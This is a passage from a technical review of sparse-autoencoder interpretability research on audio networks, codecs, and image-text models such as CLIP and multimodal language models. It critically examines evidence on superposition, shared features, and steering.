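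The result depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing 3–6% of the latents was enough. The researchers prefer the classifier without a penalty because it can use any remaining trace of the vowel, but it converged poorly, and they had more latents than training examples. In the reverse experiment, one or two latents were enough to recognise a vowel. So a vowel can be easy to recognise from a single latent even when a thousand others also carry traces of it.

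Aparin and colleagues report that removing a concept takes only tens of latents in text, fewer than they needed in audio. But the text study they cite, by Farrell and colleagues, tested whether a language model could still answer questions after an intervention. That is a much easier standard to meet than the one used for audio, which was to prevent any new classifier from finding the concept, so the comparison doesn't show that audio features are more spread out than text features.

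### A comparison with brain recordings

AudioSAE also compares latents with electrical activity recorded from the scalps of 19 people listening to an audiobook. From each network, the researchers picked 1,000 latents that fired at least once per second on average and tested whether each latent's activity predicted the signal at one electrode up to half a second later. After correction for the number of tests, about 1.5% of the HuBERT latents and 1% of the Whisper latents were significantly related to the signal.

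That is more than chance would produce, but many of these latents respond to particular vowels. Vowels are louder than most consonants, so the brain signal may just follow the loudness of the speech. Without a comparison with loudness or with the networks' own neurons, the result is very weak evidence that brains and networks share features.

### Codecs

Aparin and colleagues also trained an SAE on EnCodec's encoder, but only about as many latents ever fired as the encoder has dimensions. They left the codec out of their study because its latent space wasn't sparse enough. One would expect this result from a network that can discard very little, but a single badly trained SAE could also produce it.

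Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar with many SAEs of different widths and penalties. Between 55% and 95% of the latents for EnCodec were inactive. Even the narrowest SAE had 2,048 latents, so at least 100 must have been active at a time, while EnCodec's vectors have only 128 dimensions. For another codec, WavTokenizer, over 99% of the latents were inactive. Paek and colleagues take this as a sign that its tokens already separate features well. A simpler explanation is that WavTokenizer describes each frame by a single entry from one list, so an SAE with one latent per entry could reconstruct every frame with one active latent.

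EnCodec instead approximates each vector with a sum of entries from several lists. At 6 kilobits per second it uses eight lists of 1,024 entries, so each quantized vector is exactly a sum of eight out of 8,192 fixed vectors in 128 dimensions. This has the form of the superposition picture, with many directions and few active at once. But the entries are trained for efficient compression, so even though the code is exactly sparse, they need not correspond to any interpretable property of the sound.

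The number of lists may also explain a result by Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*. They averaged each codec's vectors over a recording and measured how well a classifier could tell American from British accents before and after the SAE. When the number of latents the SAE could use was limited to 5% of the codec's dimensions, the score for EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second fell by 16 to 20 points. At 1.5 kilobits, where EnCodec uses two lists, it fell by 7 to 10 points. Both started from about the same score, so the larger drop at 6 kilobits isn't due to a difference in how much accent information they contain.

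The other three codecs also lost less than 10 points, but that comparison is less fair because a 5% limit allows seven active latents for EnCodec's 128 dimensions and 52 for a codec with 1,024 dimensions.

Wang and colleagues then separated which latents were active from how strongly they fired. In DAC, a codec trained only to reproduce sound, the strengths alone preserved the accent better than the identities of the active latents did. In two codecs whose training also drew on self-supervised speech encoders, the identities mattered more. This resembles the distinction between value-coding and presence-coding features, and suggests that the training objective can affect which kind of coding a codec uses for the same speech.

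### Directions for speech sounds

The best test of whether audio features are directions compares activations for speech sounds directly, without SAEs. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied the large versions of HuBERT and two related encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. If voicing (vibration of the vocal cords) and the place where the mouth closes each have a direction, then the activation for [b], minus that for [d], plus that for [t], should be close to the activation for [p]. Subtracting [d] from [b] removes the voicing they share and leaves only the difference between closing the lips and raising the tongue.

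Such sums worked even for single frames, and in some layers they worked much more often than they did for spectrograms. The required accuracy was modest, because a sum only had to resemble its target more than different sounds resemble each other on average.

The researchers also found that one frame carries information about the neighbouring sounds. They estimated one direction for "this sound is voiced" and another for "the previous sound is voiced", and the two were nearly at right angles. This is informative because the network could have used the same direction for voicing in both positions, which would have made it impossible to tell which sound was voiced. A small cosine between arbitrary directions would mean little. Within one position, the directions for related features overlapped, and those for nasal and voiced sounds, for example, had a positive cosine.

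These results support linear directions with some orthogonality between them, but they don't support superposition. The study covers eight features at five positions, and the resulting 40 directions could all be orthogonal in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Voicing is also common, because all ordinary vowels and many consonants are voiced.

### Networks that generate music and speech

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained SAEs on two sizes of MusicGen, a transformer that generates music as a sequence of audio tokens. They found latents for specific sounds, including taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and electronic beeps. They kept only latents that fired in 1% to 25% of their ten-second clips. At the widest setting, 2,344 of 65,536 latents in an early layer of the large model met this criterion, but no layer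 of the small model had more than 59 that did.

These are poor estimates of the number of features, because the filter works on whole clips. A clip contains about 500 frames, so a latent that fired at random on one frame in a thousand would appear in 39% of clips, and the filter would reject it as too common.

Singh and colleagues then steered the large model along the latents' directions. For 15% to 35% of the latents, depending on the layer and SAE, a separate audio network rated the output as more similar to the clips that activate the latent most. In a listening test of the 50 most steerable latents, ten people heard an example of the target and chose the closest of three clips. They chose the steered clip 66 times out of 100, and the unsteered clip and one steered in a random direction 17 times each. So some latents clearly affect the music in the expected way, but the listening test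 covered only the most steerable ones.

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison between text and audio. It examines CosyVoice3, in which a small language model reads text tokens and produces speech tokens, with both kinds passing through the same layers. A single SAE per layer, with 16,384 latents and an average of 50 active, handled both. In layer 4, the SAE explained 99% of the variance for both kinds of token. By layer 20, the variance explained was 8 percentage points lower for speech than for text.

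Speech activations thus seem somewhat harder to describe with a few latents, but only in some layers. The comparison is imperfect because the SAE fixes only the average number of active latents, so speech and text tokens may use different numbers. The network also has to predict the speech tokens but not the text tokens it is given.

Text latents were easier to describe than speech latents. A language model asked to pick out the examples that fit a description scored 0.92 for text latents and 0.65 for speech latents, where 0.5 is chance. That gap may reflect how well the language model understands one-second sound clips. Steering gave clearer results. Strengthening one latent raised the estimated probability of laughter from 2% to 79%, and steering another changed the duration of voiced speech from 4.0 seconds to between 2.8 and 10.6 seconds.

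In a second paper with the same main title as the first, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) steered five codecs. Gender shifted most reliably, age and accent less so, and the speech generally became harder to understand. For one codec they also steered random latents, which hardly changed the perceived gender. This control is weakened because only the selected latents were required to fire reasonably often. The method changes only latents that are already active, so the random ones may have had fewer chances to affect the speech.

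### Steering Whisper away from false detections

Whisper sometimes transcribes fluent sentences from recordings that contain only noise. AudioSAE tests whether steering can prevent this. It trains a classifier to predict from the SAE latents when Whisper will wrongly detect speech, then shifts the 100 most important latents in the opposite direction. Averaged over three collections of non-speech recordings, false detections fell from 37% to 11%. Adding a single vector computed from the difference between average activations instead lowered them to 22%. SAE steering raised the word error rate on clear speech from 5.1% to 5.5%. Steering three times as strongly removed nearly all false detections but raised the error rate to 98%.

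Part of the improvement may come from the SAE's reconstruction rather than the chosen latents. On one of the three collections, replacing Whisper's activations with that reconstruction, without steering, lowered false detections from 51% to 36%.

A June 2026 follow-up by Aparin, Popov and colleagues, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, uses separate recordings for tuning and testing. It counts a false detection when a noise recording passes Whisper's own filters. On the small Whisper model, SAE steering lowered the false detection rate from 73% to 14%. For the large model, the paper compares its methods with Calm-Whisper, which switches off or retrains the attention heads most responsible for the problem. The table gives results on a collection of city sounds.

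| Method (large Whisper) | False detections | Word errors, clear speech | Word errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 96% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Steering activations | 90% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Steering SAE latents, one layer | 31% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Steering SAE latents, two layers | 20% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Switching off attention heads | 24% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Retraining attention heads | 16% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

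Retraining is better on every measure, but SAE steering leaves Whisper's weights unchanged. The comparison with activation steering doesn't show that the SAE causes the improvement, because a trained classifier chose the latents, whereas activation steering used only a difference between averages. Classifiers predicted false detections about equally well from raw activations and from latents, so a fairer baseline would steer the raw activations along the classifier's direction.

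The steering also made Chinese transcription much worse. On one test set, the large Whisper model's character error rate rose from 11% to 39% with steering in one layer and to 66% with two. Reconstruction alone, averaged over layers, raised it to 21%. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the SAE had seen no Chinese speech in training. An SAE's latents depend on its training recordings as well as on the network.

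### Which claims have evidence in audio

In May 2025, Singh and colleagues described their work as, to their knowledge, the first use of SAEs in audio, and there still seem to be only about a dozen papers on the subject. Georgii Aparin is an author of three of the papers cited above. Others focus on naming or controlling latents, including *AR&D* (2026), which describes concepts in audio language models, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026).

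The best-supported claim is that networks use at least some of the features researchers find, because steering those features changes what Whisper, MusicGen and CosyVoice3 produce. There is also good evidence that networks represent speech sounds as linear directions. Nobody seems to have looked for curved features in audio as Fel and colleagues did in vision, although pitch and loudness are obvious candidates. The evidence that features are nearly orthogonal comes only from small sets of features with plenty of dimensions available.

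The papers largely assume the two claims that matter most for superposition, that few features are active at once and that a network has more features than dimensions. Researchers set the number of active latents themselves, usually at 50, and the codec results suggest that a small number doesn't suit every audio network. None of these papers compares a count of recoverable features with the number of dimensions. *AudioSAE* presents superposition as background but doesn't test it.

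Audio would be a good domain for separating the effects of data and objective, because researchers can train a recogniser, a self-supervised encoder and a codec on the same recordings. If all three had the same architecture and width, and the codec still needed many more latents than the recogniser for an equally good reconstruction, the difference would have to come from what each network has to preserve.

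## Whether images and text share the same features

A photograph of a baseball game and the caption "boys playing baseball" are very different inputs, but a network could represent both with a feature for baseball. This can happen in three ways:

- Two networks learn the same features, although one saw only images and the other only text.
- A network trained to match photographs with captions uses the same direction for baseball in both.
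- A language model that receives images reuses the features it already has for text.

### Networks trained separately

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on similar representations as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis. In a common test, researchers give photographs to an image network and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they find the ten others that produce the most similar activations. They do the same for each caption, then count how many of the ten neighbours are the same in both lists. With 1,000 pairs, about 1% of neighbours would match by chance.

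Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested whether shared sparse features explain this agreement. They used 24 networks, including image networks, language models and networks trained on captioned images, and gave each an SAE with 16,384 latents. Neighbours usually matched more closely when the researchers compared latents instead of raw activations. The improvement was clearest between image and text networks, and most of the few exceptions were pairs of networks from the same modality.

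This fits the idea that networks share features but arrange them differently. However, the researchers discarded latents that fired on more than 10% of inputs, which removes much of what all inputs have in common. Subtracting the average from the raw activations also made every pair of networks agree more, so part of the improvement may come simply from removing what the inputs have in common.

Bangachev and colleagues also paired the latents of different networks one to one. The total correlation was thousands of standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the inputs. That rules out chance but doesn't show that the match is close, because with many inputs even a weak relation produces a difference this large. Among text networks, agreement was higher for common words than for rare ones. If the same is true of features, the least consistent between networks may be the rare ones, which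 are the best candidates for superposition.

Image and text networks agree to a limited extent. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that an image network and a text network trained separately can agree more than the two halves of a network trained to match images with captions, but far less than two networks of the same modality. This agreement also requires clean, informative captions.

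The training objective also affects how closely text and image networks align. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text network with 109 million parameters that learns by predicting representations instead of words. It was trained on the text accompanying 940 million web images. Its alignment score with image networks was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for the best language model tested, which has 72 billion parameters, and 0.124 for CLIP's text encoder. CLIP's encoder also learned from captions, so training on captions can't fully explain the higher score.

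Matching individual latents is a stricter test. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on embedding models from two companies. About 11,000 latents (8%) had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. These percentages may understate how much the models share. Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs trained on one model had poorly matching directions, but each SAE's latents, taken together, described a given feature manifold in nearly the same way.

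### How superposition can hide agreement

Liu and colleagues, whose calculation for comparing brains appeared earlier, apply the same argument to artificial networks. Most similarity measures start from dot products between activations. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, the dot product for two inputs is

$$h \cdot h' = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, f'_j\, (w_i \cdot w_j)$$

Two networks can have the same feature values $f_i$ and $f'_j$ but different overlaps $w_i \cdot w_j$. Suppose one photograph contains only a dog and another only a bicycle. If the dog and bicycle directions have a cosine of 0.3 in one network and −0.3 in another, the representations of the photographs are somewhat similar in the first network and somewhat opposite in the second, although both networks represent the same two features.

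To test this on real networks, Liu and colleagues trained SAEs jointly on pairs of image networks, using DINO and CLIP. They then used linear regression to predict one network's activations from either the other network's raw activations or its SAE latents. The latents usually gave better predictions.

This is weaker support for superposition than it appears. The joint training optimized each network's latents to reconstruct the other network's activations, which is nearly what the test measures. There were also twice as many latents as dimensions, which gives the regression more predictors. Both networks process images, so the result doesn't show whether superposition hides agreement between images and text.

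### Contrastive training and the modality gap

CLIP learns from batches of photographs with captions. Its image network turns photograph $i$ into a vector $x_i$ of length 1, and its text network turns caption $j$ into a vector $y_j$ of length 1. For each photograph, training minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_i \cdot y_j/\tau}}$$

and it does the same for each caption with the roles reversed. The loss is low when a photograph is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. The number $\tau$, which CLIP learns, sets how much a given difference in similarity matters.

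This objective doesn't force a photograph and its caption to have the same vector. Suppose every image vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1, which carries the meaning, and a fixed part of length $a$, which is the same for every image. Text vectors have the same structure but a different fixed part, and the fixed parts are at right angles to each other and to all the shared parts. After the vectors are scaled to length 1, the similarity between an image and a text is the dot product of their shared parts divided by $1+a^2$. Dividing by this constant doesn't change the order of the captions, and a smaller $\tau$ compensates for the smaller similarities.

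With $a = 1.5$, a perfectly matching photograph and caption have a cosine of 0.31, while two photographs with unrelated shared parts have a cosine of 0.69. The images and texts therefore lie in separate regions, even though every shared feature has the same direction in both. Real networks show this separation, known as the modality gap, which Liang and colleagues described in 2022. Proposed causes include the narrow cones that embeddings tend to occupy, the dynamics of contrastive training and mismatched pairs in the data.

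### Latents that fire for one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on four networks, using 600,000 embeddings of photographs and captions from the COCO collection. Three of the networks, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, learned to match images with captions, while AIMv2 learned by predicting its input piece by piece. For each latent, the researchers divided its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. A latent that scores 1 fires only for images, and one that scores 0 fires only for text.

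Most latents in all four networks scored close to 0 or 1. When the researchers weighted latents by average activation, almost all of the weight was at these two extremes.

The most active latents were consistent across training runs. Across five SAEs trained on SigLIP2 from different random starts, the average similarity between matched directions was 0.16 for all 4,096 latents but 0.92 for the 512 most active, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Shifting the image-to-text ratio from 5:1 to 1:5 changed how many latents of each kind the SAE found, but the most active ones stayed much the same.

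A latent that fires only for images or only for text may not have a direction that separates the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each latent's direction to classify embeddings as image or text. Many directions, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than guessing, although those of the most active latents were generally almost perfect.

This happens because an SAE keeps only the strongest responses. Suppose the values of text embeddings along some direction follow a bell curve, and those of image embeddings follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. With equal numbers of each, the best cut-off classifies only 69% of them correctly. But if a latent fires only when the value is more than three standard deviations above the text average, 94% of its firings will be on images.

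To find links between image and text latents, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The average is over matching photographs and captions, and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. The score is high if the two directions are similar and latent $i$ tends to fire on photographs whose captions activate latent $j$. An image latent for surfboards, for instance, had links to a group of text latents for related descriptions.

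The bridge scores of all pairs of latents add up to the average dot product between the reconstructions of matching photographs and captions, so each score measures how much one pair of latents contributes to that similarity. But the score doesn't subtract the similarity of mismatched photographs and captions, which contrastive training compares with that of matching ones. Two latents with similar directions that fire on nearly every photograph and every caption would have a high score without helping to tell one caption from another.

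### Different directions for one concept

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings from the same network. They looked for pairs of latents that fired together on matching photographs and captions, and measured the cosine between the two latents' directions.

If each concept had one direction for both images and text, the cosine between matching image and text latents should be close to 1. In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, pairs that fired together more often had more similar directions, but even pairs with a correlation above 0.8 typically had cosines clearly below 1. The image and text latents for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.58, and a pair that responded to police officers had a cosine of 0.50. Larger versions of the networks gave similar results.

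A cosine of 0.58 is still far from independence, since random directions in the 512-dimensional shared space of CLIP's smaller models have cosines of about 0.04 in size. The two baseball directions might share an identical baseball part and differ only in a part specific to each modality. If the shared part has length 1 and the modality-specific parts each have length 0.85, at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine is 0.58. SAEs also estimate directions imperfectly, so the natural baseline would be the cosine between matched latents of two SAEs trained on images alone.

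Lee and colleagues also prove that if there is a modality gap, at least one concept must have different directions in images and text. But they assume that a photograph and its caption contain the same features in the same amounts. The earlier example with fixed parts doesn't meet this assumption because the fixed parts are features that only one modality has, so it has a gap even though all the shared features have identical directions. Real photographs and captions don't meet it either, since photographs contain many details that their captions leave out.

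The paper's analysis of SAEs doesn't depend on that proof. If a concept has two directions and the SAE has enough latents, it reconstructs the data best by giving each direction its own latent. If it has too few, it may merge nearby directions into one halfway between them. When the cosine between the two directions is $\rho$, merging loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared size, or 21% for the baseball pair. Whether images and text seem to share a latent can therefore depend on how many latents the SAE has.

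Lee and colleagues propose keeping the two SAEs separate and matching their latents afterwards. They tested this on CLIP by comparing the latent values of photographs and captions. The table shows how often the right match ranked first, and how often the latent values gave the right label for an ImageNet photograph.

| Method | Caption found for photograph | Photograph found for caption | ImageNet label |
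|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE with Iso-Energy penalty | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse penalty | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Both penalties encourage photographs and captions to activate the same latents. Without matching, the separate SAEs fail because latent 1,000 in one is unrelated to latent 1,000 in the other. Matching renumbers the latents without changing their directions, so the improvement shows that many image latents have text counterparts. It doesn't show that separate directions were necessary, because the researchers could have applied the same matching to the shared SAE.

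In a further test, the researchers chose a text latent for each of 80 kinds of object and added the direction of its image counterpart to photographs without that object. The photographs nearest the result contained the object more often than they did with the other methods.

Lee and colleagues suggest that rare concepts should have the least similar directions. They argue that contrastive training rewards similarity between matching pairs, and that a concept contributes to that similarity in proportion to how often and how strongly it is active. Training should therefore align rare concepts less than common ones.

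### A dictionary with shared latents

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) assume that if images and text share a concept, its latent should have the same average squared activation on both. They call this the Iso-Energy Assumption.

To favour such dictionaries, they added a small term to the SAE's loss that rewards similar latent values for a photograph and its caption. They first tested this on artificial data. When the shared features had identical directions in both modalities, the term raised recovery of the true features from 29% to 52% on a measure of matching. When the directions differed, the SAEs with and without the term both scored about 82%, so the term didn't create false shared features.

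They then trained both kinds of SAE on six networks. The table's second column divides the similarity between photographs and captions that comes from latents active for both modalities by the similarity that comes from latents active for only one. A ratio above 1 means that shared latents contribute more. The third column shows how much recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network loses when the single-modality latents are removed. Each cell lists the ordinary SAE first and the aligned SAE second.

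| Network | Shared to single-modality contribution | Recall lost | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33, 4.23 | 0.224, 0.125 | 86%, 84% |
| CLIP, large | 1.57, 4.09 | 0.039, 0.021 | 79%, 79% |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07, 16.02 | 0.037, 0.018 | 75%, 74% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74, 16.58 | 0.001, 0.000 | 76%, 75% |
| SigLIP | 1.37, 2.18 | 0.023, 0.006 | 79%, 78% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71, 1.48 | 0.007, −0.006 | 88%, 89% |

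The aligned SAE relied more on shared latents in every network. The increase was more than tenfold, as the paper describes it, only in the smaller CLIP. In the others it was between 1.6 and 3.9 times. The smaller CLIP is also the exception to the claim that single-modality latents are dispensable, since removing them there still lowered recall by 0.125.

For the other networks, removing single-modality latents hardly affected retrieval but nearly closed the modality gap. Earlier researchers had tried to close the gap by shifting the image and text embeddings so that their averages matched. In the comparison by Dhimoïla and colleagues, this left the two distributions well separated, so the gap is more than a fixed offset. The shift also lowered recall to 0.80, whereas removing the latents kept it at about 0.9.

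They also used the shared latents to edit embeddings. Adding the embedding of "is not red but blue" to that of a ruby photograph should give something close to the embedding of a sapphire photograph. But adding the whole text embedding also brings in text-specific features, which move the result away from the embeddings of real photographs. Adding only the shared latents of the text reduced this problem in all six networks. On a scale where lower is better, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.77 for CLIP and from 0.99 to 0.61 for SigLIP2, without making retrieval worse on a fashion benchmark.

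### Where the three studies conflict

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe links between separate image and text latents, while Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute the connection to shared latents. Both groups agree that the most active latents belong to one modality. They used different SAEs and data, and the choice of SAE seems to matter a great deal. In the table's CLIP results, most of the similarity came from single-modality latents with the ordinary dictionary and from shared latents with the aligned one, although their explained variance differed by only two percentage points, so embeddings alone may not determine which description is right.

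The disagreement with Lee and colleagues concerns directions. In their simplified analysis of a single concept, the Iso-Energy term merges an image direction and a text direction only if its weight exceeds

$$\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

For the baseball pair, with a cosine of 0.58, this is 0.53. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of about 0.0001, which would merge only directions with a cosine above 0.9999. If the analysis carries over to real dictionaries, their term was far too weak to merge different directions. It could still have selected a dictionary with more shared latents from several that reconstruct the data about equally well.

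The retrieval results seem to conflict partly because the tests measure different things. Lee and colleagues compared lists of latent values, so two latents with nearly parallel directions count as completely different. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared embeddings rebuilt from the latents, where nearly parallel directions count as nearly the same. An SAE can therefore do badly on the first test and well on the second.

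Researchers could compare directions without an SAE by subtracting the average embedding of photographs without baseball from the average of photographs with it, doing the same for captions, and measuring the cosine between the two differences. The subtraction cancels any fixed offset between the modalities. A cosine near 1 would be strong evidence for a shared direction. A lower cosine would not by itself show that the directions differ, because the differences would also include things that go with baseball, such as grass in photographs or team names in captions.

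### Text features in language models that receive images

The best-known example of a text feature that responds to images comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionary only on text, but a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on photographs of it. Latents for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure responded to relevant images too.

The dictionary was trained without images, so its training can't have created the match between images and text. But the model can process images, so the model's training may have aligned its representations of images and text. The researchers also chose these latents because they were easy to interpret. The examples show that some features are shared, but not how much of an image's activation the text dictionary can explain.

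In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP's image network to the language model Gemma 2 2B and kept the weights of both fixed, so the language model could not adapt to images. They trained only a linear map between the two, on about 1.3 million examples of images with text. The map turned each image into 256 vectors, which the language model processed like tokens.

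The researchers then applied existing SAEs, trained on Gemma's text activations, to these image tokens. The SAEs reconstructed them poorly in the early layers. Around layer 18 of 26, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents settled at values similar to those for text, and the descriptions of the strongest latents began to match what the photograph showed.

Training didn't reward the linear map for fitting the SAEs, so the matching descriptions are good evidence of reuse. The image tokens also came before the question, and this kind of language model passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the matching latents can't have come from words in the question. The lower reconstruction error is weaker evidence, because late layers prepare to predict words, and a language model may turn many kinds of input into something that resembles text there.

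*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same late agreement in Gemma but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where image tokens fit the text SAEs only when training enforced the fit.

The VISTA method adds the SAE's reconstruction error on image tokens to the loss of the linear map. With this added term, agreement appeared from the first layers in every language model tested, and the strongest latents matched the contents of the photograph about three times as often. This shows that text features can carry much of what the model needs, but it doesn't show how an ordinary model represents images, because training imposed the alignment. The added term slightly lowered benchmark scores for the smallest model, had mixed effects on a larger Gemma, and improved most scores for Llama.

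Kravets and colleagues also removed or replaced objects by shifting image tokens along text directions. For example, they made the model describe a running dog as a running cat. They report improvements of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement over methods that steer the image network. So the language model uses these directions for images after VISTA training.

The image network determines whether such features appear in the right place. With Gemma 2 2B, the token that most strongly activated a latent for an object lay within that object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2, but 20% for CLIP. A text latent for "cat" can thus fire on a background patch because the photograph contains a cat elsewhere.

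Other studies adapt or retrain the SAE. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) starts with SAEs from a language model and continues training them on a version of the model that accepts images. Training on text tokens kept the latents close to the originals, while training on image tokens rotated them considerably in the early layers. This fits the poor reconstruction in early layers that Venhoff and colleagues observed. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes SAEs trained on a mixture of image and text tokens from LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that accepts images. Lee and colleagues' argument applies here too, because dictionary size may affect whether related image and text features share a latent.

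*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares the most active 1% of latents for images and text of the same ImageNet class in LLaVA 1.5. Most classes had some overlap, but the paper presents this result as preliminary. Latents that activate strongly for every class would also produce overlap, so the comparison needs a baseline that pairs images and text from different classes.

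Steering provides another kind of evidence. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) takes directions found in text for four types of concept, such as counting and spatial relations, and applies them to models that receive images. An improvement suggests that the directions matter for visual questions, but they might work by changing how the model handles the question rather than how it represents the image.

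### Shared features and unequal superposition

Even if images and text had exactly the same features, the features could be in superposition to different degrees. In Bangachev and colleagues' model, the list of features present in an input is the same for all networks, but each network learns its own feature directions, so the directions can overlap more in one network than in another.

A network's width affects how much its features' directions overlap. If an image network with 768 dimensions and a language model with 4,096 both stored the same 10,000 features, the image network would have 13 features per dimension and the language model 2.4. Random directions would typically overlap more than twice as much in the image network. Across the networks that Bangachev and colleagues studied, the latents' directions overlapped less in the wider ones.

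The number of features active at once can also differ, even in a joint space where images and text use the same directions. A photograph of a street shows the sky, windows, shadows and dozens of objects, while its caption may mention only a bus. For this reason, Bangachev and colleagues allowed 128 active latents for image networks and 32 for text networks. They chose these numbers rather than measuring them. As an illustration, with that many active features and random directions in 768 dimensions, the typical interference on an absent feature would be 0.41 of a feature's size for images and 0.20 for captions.

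How often a feature occurs also differs between images and text. The sky appears in many outdoor photographs, but captions seldom mention it. In the toy networks, common features were the first to get dimensions of their own, so an image network should be more likely than a text network to keep "sky" separate from other features. Each network also has to store features that the other doesn't need, such as motion blur or grammatical tense, and these compete with the shared ones for space.

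## How well sparse autoencoders work outside language

A sparse autoencoder can succeed in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion. If it reconstructs activations well, its latents keep most of the information in those activations, but principal components can do that too. If a latent has a readable label, the activations carry information about the labeled concept, though later layers may not use it. If changing a latent changes the output as expected, later layers respond to that latent's direction. This bears directly on the fifth claim, that the network uses the features researchers find. But a large change can produce activations that don't normally occur, and the network's response to those is weaker evidence of how it ordinarily works.

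An SAE could pass all these tests on a layer where every feature has its own dimension, so passing them does not show superposition. SAEs can therefore be useful where the superposition picture is wrong.

### Clearer units in image networks

Researchers often judge a latent by looking at the images that activate it most. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turned this judgment into a score:

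$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, measured with DINOv2. A unit scores high if the images that activate it resemble each other. To check the score, the researchers asked 71 people 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more consistent. The majority answer agreed with the score 83% of the time. Agreement rose from 57% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

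In five layers of a large CLIP model, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00. This improvement appeared even in SAEs with no more latents than the layer had neurons. The last layers of three other image networks gave similar results, including one trained without captions to fill in hidden parts of images.

However, the score exaggerates the difference between neurons and latents, because most latents are zero on most images and neurons are not. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on the 1% of images that show koalas and 0.5 on all the others. Pairs of koala images then carry only 0.04% of the total weight, so the neuron's score is close to the average similarity of any two images. A latent that responds equally to koalas but is zero on all other images has a score equal to the average similarity of two koala images. A fairer comparison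 would also set each neuron's weaker responses to zero.

Pach and colleagues got the most consistent latents overall when only one could be active per image, but those SAEs explained just 31% of the variance, compared with 75% when 50 were active. Widening the dictionary raised the overall consistency score only up to four latents per neuron. The widest dictionaries contained the highest-scoring individual latents but had lower scores overall.

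### Steering CLIP and LLaVA

Joseph and colleagues tested whether CLIP's latents affect its output. They set one latent to a fixed value on every patch and measured how the network's probabilities for a vocabulary of 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score adds up the squared changes, so it is roughly $1/n$ if steering spreads all the probability evenly over $n$ words. They called a latent steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten words. In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of latents were steerable. Of 12,000 latents sampled from the last layer, 1,322 were steerable, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon".

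Neurons passed the test about as often as latents, so the SAE's advantage comes from having 64 times as many units. A quarter of the latents (roughly 12,000) gave access to about 550 words, and a quarter of the neurons (only 192) gave access to about 50, so each neuron contributed more words on average. Running the same test on 12,000 random directions would show how much of the coverage comes from training the SAE. The researchers also used extreme steering, raising each latent until the output stopped changing.

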